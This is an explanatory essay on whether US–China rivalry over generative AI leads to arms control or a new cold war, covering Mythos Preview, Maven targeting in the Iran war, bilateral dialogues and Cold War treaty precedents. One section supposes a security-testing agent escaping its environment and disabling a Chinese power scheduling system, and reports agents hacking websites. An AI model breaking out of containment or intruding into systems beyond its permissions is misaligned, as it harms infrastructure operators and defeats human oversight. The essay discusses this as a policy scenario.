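# Arms control for generative AI or a new cold war between the United States and China

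## Why governments now speak of generative AI as they speak of weapons

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and both governments now treat them as a military matter as well as a commercial one. In 2026 the two countries' leaders discussed AI at summits, the American government ordered classified tests of what the models can do in a cyberattack, and American forces used AI to help choose targets in a war. It is an open question where the rivalry will lead, and much of the debate is about two possible outcomes, arms control and a new cold war.

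An arms control regime is a set of agreed limits between rivals on a defined military capability or conduct, with a way to check compliance and known consequences for breach. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear arms along these lines. For AI, the United States and China might both agree to hold back a dangerous capability, keep it out of certain uses, or stop it from reaching anyone else, and each could verify that the other was complying. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for an agreement of this kind, though he saw little sign of one when he wrote in June.

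The other is a deepening cold war, meaning lasting hostility between powers that arm, compete and organise allies against each other without fighting directly. In a cold war over AI, the world would divide into two blocs, each sharing technology, rules and supply chains with one power and closed to the other. A country choosing its chips and models would then also be choosing a side. Ferguson thinks a second cold war has already begun and that a crisis over Taiwan could be its most dangerous moment.

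### How a model is made and run

A trained model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a fairly simple program combines with an input to produce an output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Engineers then feed the program an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word), and an algorithm calculates a penalty based on the probability *p* assigned to the word that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* nears zero. The algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to more text.

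After training on trillions of words, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including computer code. Companies then train it further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a test. Nobody programs its abilities individually, so a finished model can surprise the people who built it.

To run the model, a company loads the weights onto its chips, which repeat the calculation for every fragment of every answer without changing the weights. If the company also lets the model issue commands to a computer and read the results, the model can carry out a long task by itself, and people call it an agent.

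Training and running a model both take computing power, which the industry calls compute. Most of it comes from data centres that house thousands of specialised chips, each performing huge numbers of multiplications at once. Making the weights is therefore very expensive, but copying them is cheap because they are only a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some companies publish their weights, and they cannot recall these open-weight models once people have downloaded them. A rival without the file can still imitate a model by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accuses Chinese companies of doing this illicitly.

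Few firms can reach the frontier because the necessary resources are scarce. The finest chip circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Nearly all of the most sophisticated chips come from factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's. Ferguson also lists electricity, elite engineers and data scientists (who he says number in the hundreds), and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. He estimates that about five companies are in the race, or a dozen at most. He counts only one real contender in Europe, France's Mistral, and found its best model in 114th place on a public ranking.

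China is a partial exception. It has no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and American export rules limit the chips it can buy, so its companies work with less compute than their American rivals. But Ferguson also lists many Chinese strengths. China generates more electricity, builds data centres faster, and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two elements that chipmakers need.

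### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering.

Among the flaws Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The Linux case was more serious, because the model combined several flaws in the kernel, the core of the software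 on most of the world's servers, so that someone with ordinary user access could take complete control of the machine.

Linking flaws matters because modern software has layers of defence, and a single flaw rarely defeats all of them. In a technical post, Anthropic described an attack on a web browser in which the model chained four flaws and broke out of both the browser's own isolation and the operating system's. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks.

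Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the model and had an interest in making it sound formidable. The core of the evidence is still solid, because the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws, and the founder of Mozilla acknowledged that the attacks on its Firefox browser had worked.

Anthropic gave access only to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair security holes before attackers had a comparable tool. The arrangement was always going to be temporary, and in October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers of access. Qualifying security professionals can apply through it to use the company's most capable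 models, including a later version of Mythos.

Naveen Krishnan, an analyst whom Ferguson cites, thinks it is apt to compare a model like this to the atomic bomb. He reasons that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender must continuously find and patch every flaw in every system, so a tool that speeds up both sides helps the attacker more. But the bomb has no equivalent of a patch. Once a maintainer repairs a flaw and users install the repair, attacks that relied on it stop working, and the model that found the flaw can help repair it. Ferguson grants that the advantage may swing back to defence over time, but he worries about the period before it does, when one country has such a model and its rival can only guess what that country might do with it.

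Anthropic attributes the model's power in cyberattack to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Customers pay for these same skills, and the model had no separate attack component that could be left out. This would further complicate everything an arms control negotiator had to do.

The American government responded within two months with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June. In it, President Donald Trump praised the industry and promised to spare it burdensome regulation, but added that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The law firm Armstrong Teasdale, in *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), highlights the order's most forceful instruction, which requires the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to set up a classified process for measuring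 what AI models can do in cyberspace, a level of secrecy that is unusual for tests of consumer software. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has also warned that somebody could use AI to produce a biological threat ten times worse than Covid.

### Maven and the war on Iran

Mythos Preview was a warning about what might happen, but AI was already being used to help kill people in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

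The American company Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven merges satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals into one display, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Much of this uses older kinds of AI. The generative part is Anthropic's Claude, which, according to the same article, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

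Maven's main effect was to speed up targeting. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

One of the targets on the first day was a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed it. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 168, including well over 100 children.

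The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and by 2018 a soccer pitch and painted play markings were visible from space. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The old classification therefore went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day.

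People disagree about how much AI is to blame. Officials told the newspaper that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials blame humans, not AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that people make the final decision on what to strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school.

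Another failure was that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90 percent, leaving one person at Central Command where there had been ten. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had still not published its own findings in late November.

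The error seems to have begun with people and a database, so Minab is poor evidence that machines now choose whom to kill. It better illustrates the risk of speed, because a wrong entry that a person might have caught in a slower process passed through a faster one. This happened partly because some of the people involved assumed that the software was checking the entries. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

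Rival governments may react before the distinction is settled. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the campaign but also almost certainly frightened America's adversaries. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, condemned the "weaponization of AI" before the Security Council in November.

### "Super intelligence" in official American usage

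American statements from the autumn of 2026 may call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", because on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use those terms instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A week earlier, he had complained to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports.

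Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set, so it would include a program that suggests films. The definition could change, because Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for Congress to enact.

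In the technology industry, "superintelligence", usually one word, means a still hypothetical intellect that exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Senator Bernie Sanders used the word in this sense when he called in early December for a ban on superintelligence. A federal agency that announces funding for "Super Intelligence", however, means ordinary AI research. The two senses now appear side by side, sometimes in the same week's news. Usage also varies within the government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

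The name "super intelligence" has also entered diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they announced covers AI in general, including the models people use today.

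## What would count as an arms control regime, and what the two governments have agreed so far

Whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue is a step towards arms control depends on what an arms control agreement must contain. The definition of a regime gives four tests. The agreement must specify the weapon, system or act it covers, set a limit that at least one party might otherwise want to exceed, provide for verification, and make clear to both parties beforehand what the injured party may do if the other breaks the limit.

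The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 met all four criteria. The United States and the Soviet Union defined what counted as a defence against long-range missiles and allowed each country two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each country monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with that monitoring. A standing commission heard complaints, and a country that thought its supreme interests were in danger could withdraw on six months' notice. In 1983 the United States used satellites to find a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

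Most agreements between rivals ask for less than this. They form a rough ladder, with the least binding at the top of this table:

| Type of agreement | What the parties do | Cold War example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Declare a common view | Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration in 1985 that nobody can win a nuclear war |
| Confidence-building measure | Talk, notify or warn, while staying free to build and act as before | The hotline of 1963 |
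| Limit on conduct | Promise not to do certain things with the forces they have | The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 |
| Limit on capability | Promise not to have certain weapons, or to have no more than a set number | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
| Verified limit | Accept a limit of either kind that the other party can check | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 |

An arms control regime is serious only if its limits are verified and breaking them has known consequences. Without verification, a limit may bind only the parties that intend to keep it. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

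A broader definition of arms control is also defensible. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), one of the founding books of the field, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin included every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. A hotline qualifies under that definition.

Some people who have worked on AI diplomacy also doubt that the nuclear standard fits. Drawing on his time as President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that an inspector can count missiles but can hardly count algorithms, let alone discern everything an algorithm can do. The same model may be used in a laboratory and in a weapon, and private companies build it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI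 risks*, want the two governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating anything like an arms control deal. They would leave export controls and open-source policy out of the discussions.

These are good reasons to value modest steps, but weaker reasons to call them arms control. If a hotline counts as an arms control regime, the United States and China nearly have one already, and there is little left to forecast.

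### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council chaired them. Each government then issued its own public summary. The Chinese ministry described "in-depth, professional, and constructive" exchanges, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The ministry also called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and expressed concern about misuse of AI, including by China.

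Sullivan concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, but he thinks it mattered that the officials met and identified areas of risk. They did not meet again for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from how the talks stalled that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Few people would disagree with that sentence, yet it took more than a year to negotiate, which suggests that progress on harder questions may be slow. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not agree to it without breaking with Russia's position.

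The Lima sentence is a shared statement that comes close to a limit on conduct, since one can infer from it that neither country will let software launch a nuclear weapon by itself. But neither government explicitly promised this or explained what human control requires. Giving an officer four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might be enough. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes that little further cooperation followed.

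### The dialogue of 2026

Talks resumed under Trump, this time as part of trade diplomacy. After he visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between governments, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. At this point they had agreed only to talk, though Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a protocol for best practices that would keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors, as 世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* reported.

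The forum took shape in September, when American and Chinese trade officials met in New York and Washington from the 20th to the 23rd, just before Xi's state visit. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents involving national security. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, took charge of it. They held a first session during those same days, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

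After Trump and Xi met on 24 September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, under which the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same wording, with "AI" in place of "SI". The AI dialogue is the seventh of its eight items.

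Such close wording suggests that officials negotiated the text together. The leaders sounded much further apart. According to the Chinese readout of their conversation, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI "must be kept under human control". Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). On 29 September, shortly after Xi returned home, Trump said he did not want to work with him on governing the technology, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. 联合早报's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported the remark.

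The September package is a confidence-building measure. The governments created a forum and promised a channel, but did not limit what either country may build or do.

Bessent and He have authority over tariffs and investment, but neither commands armed forces or cyber units. The two militaries have a separate track, and agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Their working groups met in Washington in early November and in Shanghai later that month, when they discussed unsafe encounters. Work on the memorandum has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Unless the two governments connect the tracks, a warning about a runaway AI agent might reach a finance ministry before it reaches anyone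 deciding whether to retaliate.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. The exchange of testing methods is probably the most promising item, since governments that measure a dangerous ability in the same way could later agree on a threshold for it. But it would still be a confidence-building measure, and Bessent said only that he expected it.

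It is unclear whether the two governments held another session of the dialogue in November as planned. They had settled on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. No account of a session that day or its results seems to have appeared by early December. The governments had promised only a further "exchange" by the end of November, which the Korea Times took to mean Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. They could therefore say they had kept the promise even if the negotiators did not meet.

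### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for the military use of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions he gave of the rule: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

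The broadest of these rules would require a person to take part whenever software decides to jam a drone. The narrowest would let a general approve a campaign in the morning and leave the software to choose targets for the rest of the day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has defined "major" or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is also far vaguer than the red lines that outside experts have proposed.

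The head of US Central Command says people made the final decision on what to strike in the war on Iran. If so, the campaign complied with even the broadest version of the rule, and the missiles still hit the school in Minab. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

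The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, VOA reports. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The evidence for the military part therefore comes mainly from Bessent's television interview. Bessent also insisted that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and in the same week the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

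If the two governments wrote the rule down and defined its terms, it would be their first limit on conduct for AI. For now it is a shared statement, broader than the Lima statement but less firm, because both governments endorsed the same wording in Lima.

### What such measures achieved in the Cold War

Lonergan, writing shortly before Shenzhen, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk that an accident escalates. She argues that they are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or alter the balance of power between them, and they come with no verification or enforcement. She still thinks they could be useful. Both countries want the military advantages of AI, but both also worry about how it might affect decisions about nuclear weapons.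 As early as 2021, China warned in an official paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

She is right about the September package. It fails the tests of limit, verification and consequences, and arguably the test of a defined object too, since nobody has defined an "incident". It is harder to judge whether measures like these lead to anything stronger, but the two best-known American and Soviet examples help somewhat.

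During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline. This was the "red telephone" to which people have compared the AI incident channel. It consisted of a pair of teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send messages or to be truthful in them.

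Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. It also helped that they could watch where the planes went.

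Six weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline was not yet running, so it can hardly have caused the treaty. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis probably sped up both agreements.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement went further. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The two navies negotiated and signed the agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to give notice of exercises that might endanger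 shipping, report collisions through its attachés, and meet with the other yearly to review complaints.

Dangerous encounters became less common. In October 1973, when another Arab-Israeli war drew both fleets into the eastern Mediterranean, the crews mostly kept to the rules. The agreement nearly passed all four tests, although the only consequences of a breach were a complaint at the next meeting and the possible end of the agreement. Verification took little effort because the crew of a threatened ship could see the violation and photograph it.

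But neither navy gave up any ships because of it. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a temporary cap on missile launchers the next day, but those came out of separate talks that had begun in 1969. In both cases, confidence-building measures made the Cold War safer while the arms race continued. There is little sign that they led to arms limits by themselves.

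They also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, who declined.

### An AI agent in the other country's network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent for security work, and the agent gets out of its test environment and shuts down a Chinese power company's scheduling system. This is plausible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Australian government didn't learn of that June breach until September.

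The engineers in the Chinese control room would see commands arriving from rented American servers. The commands might come from a runaway agent, from criminals who had rented the servers, or from the American military. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

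For the incident channel to help, the company would first have to notice what its agent had done and tell Washington. US officials would have to decide the case was serious enough to report, and someone with authority in Beijing would have to take the message. The message would need enough detail for Chinese engineers to act on, such as the addresses of the servers, the passwords the agent was using and a way to cut it off. The September texts require none of this. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

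Chinese negotiators seem well aware of the gaps. In early October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster listed the questions they wanted to settle in November, which the Lianhe Zaobao report cited above repeats. They wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk, which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control, which events a country must report, how soon and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report one. The account argued that spoken promises were not enough. Bessent has said that the talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If the two governments answered the Chinese questions in writing, the channel would begin to resemble the Incidents at Sea Agreement, with a defined scope, a duty to report and some consequence for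 failing to do so.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since an attacker would also say it was an accident. The best proof would be the agent's logs, but Chinese experts could learn from them how the model got in and what else it can do, so American officials might refuse to hand them over. Johnson did not have this problem in 1967, because Soviet forces could watch the planes. Neither government is likely to report its own espionage, so if Washington said nothing, Beijing could not tell whether American officials were hiding an operation or had not yet heard from the company.

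The reverse case is harder. A criminal gang in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model, build an agent with it and use the agent to shut down an American hospital. The Chinese company that trained the model would have no logs and no way to switch the agent off, and Chinese officials might first hear about the attack from the US government. The two governments have not agreed on whether this would count as a Chinese incident.

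## What an agreement could limit

Before the United States and China could limit AI, they would have to agree on what to limit. They could restrict what AI does in war, how much computing power goes into training a model, how capable a model may be overall, or whether it may have particular dangerous abilities. A government that wanted to cheat would do so differently in each case. Earlier treaties offer some guidance, because nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart and negotiators had to distinguish between the two.

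### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difficulty of arms control to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people build and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

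When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), satellite pictures are not enough, and inspectors have to check on site. When the technology is widely used (high integration), inspectors checking one weapon will also see military and trade secrets that the treaty does not cover. A technology with both traits therefore needs intrusive inspections that no government wants to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

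They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, which made 29 episodes in all. Their results add up as follows:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| High | High | 16 | 16 | Warships |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
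| Low | High | 5 | 1 | Biological agents since 1953 |

All 18 episodes involving a distinguishable technology produced some kind of agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 involving an indistinguishable one. Distinguishability seems to matter more than integration.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Victors imposed three of the agreements on defeated countries, and the lack of a ban on motor vehicles is hardly a diplomatic failure. Vaynman and Volpe also give chemical agents and modern biological agents identical scores, since both are rare in armies, common in industry, and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. They put the two in different rows because biotechnology companies resisted inspection more than chemical companies did. That is a reasonable explanation of what happened, but a negotiator could not have predicted it from the scores.

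Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and missiles, so American officials wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the late 1960s missiles were going into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily distinguished the two. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the two governments capped their missile launchers. Other scholars credit better satellite surveillance, but the 1971 estimate focused on differences between the rockets themselves.

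The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but failed to reach an agreement. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration later concluded that it could not verify a ban without inspections and could not risk what inspectors would learn.

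### The Biological Weapons Convention

The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the building looks the same from outside. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided this problem by banning only the use of such weapons in war, which is comparatively easy to see. The 1972 convention also banned developing and possessing them. Its limits depend on purpose, so a country may keep dangerous germs in types and amounts that it can justify for peaceful work.

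Negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors. American officials did not insist on it. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and officials thought the weapons had too little military value to give Moscow a strong reason to cheat.

Soviet leaders valued biological weapons more highly than American leaders did. They ran much of their growing secret programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no right to inspect, and the convention's remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western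 governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

In the 1990s governments tried to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The effort had collapsed by the end of 2002. Vaynman and Volpe wonder whether no treaty would have been better than one with such weak compliance. That may be too harsh, because the convention made biological weapons disreputable and no government now admits to having any, but it did not restrain the country Washington most wanted to restrain.

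### Where generative AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The signs that a system has a military purpose would be in its code, and governments would refuse to show that code because similar code runs in so many of their other weapons and products. This prediction extrapolates from their data, which leave out technologies that are not weapons by themselves, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, because governments gain little from limiting them. Language models are arguably closer to these technologies than to weapons.

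Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied the scheme to foundation models, the large general models on which developers build chatbots, agents and other products. Hickey, then at OpenAI, agreed that they are highly integrated and mostly hard to distinguish, but argued that distinguishability varies with the stage of development:

- Training takes data, algorithms and compute, all of which serve civilian and military aims equally well. Hickey thought compute the most promising of them for telling the two apart.
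- Once trained, a general model is harder to classify than a narrow one. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also sort casualties on a battlefield.
- Developers then build products around the model. A system that plans a company's deliveries could plan an army's.
- In deployment, more depends on rules and institutions, such as who may use the model, whether the company works with a defence ministry, and how much it costs to fit the model to military hardware.

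Most of this still holds at the end of 2026, and integration has gone further since 2024. The Claude models that write code for ordinary companies also ranked targets for Maven in the war on Iran, and an inspector could not have found a separate military part in Mythos Preview. Deployment policies protect less than Hickey hoped, since they do not bind anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The case for limiting compute has also weakened, because developers now get much more out of each calculation.

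An agreement could still limit the later stages. A model's weights do not reveal whether it is a weapon, but a drone or a nuclear command centre is easier to recognise. Hickey therefore suggested red lines for military competition and limits on specific weapon platforms.

### Military uses

Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend that agreements on technologies in the dead zone limit what governments do instead of what they possess, as the Geneva Protocol did. The drawback is that the injured country learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

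The most detailed recent proposals of this kind come from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings published them in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

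The nuclear launch rule is the simplest, and it would turn the Lima statement into a promise. The obvious way to evade it is to leave the launch decision to an officer but use software to select the information that officer sees. The same article cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who found signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) describes a similar danger in automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. An officer with this bias would satisfy the rule but add little judgment.

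A rule for cyberattacks is harder to apply. If somebody breaks into a Chinese command network, Chinese engineers can detect the intrusion but probably can't tell whether an American officer ordered it or an AI agent started it alone. Sisson draws the line between those two cases. A complete ban on attacking such networks would be easier to judge, but it would require both militaries to give up an option they may want in a war. In 2015 the two governments tried a rule that also depended on a hidden fact, promising not to steal trade secrets by computer "with the intent of" helping their own companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

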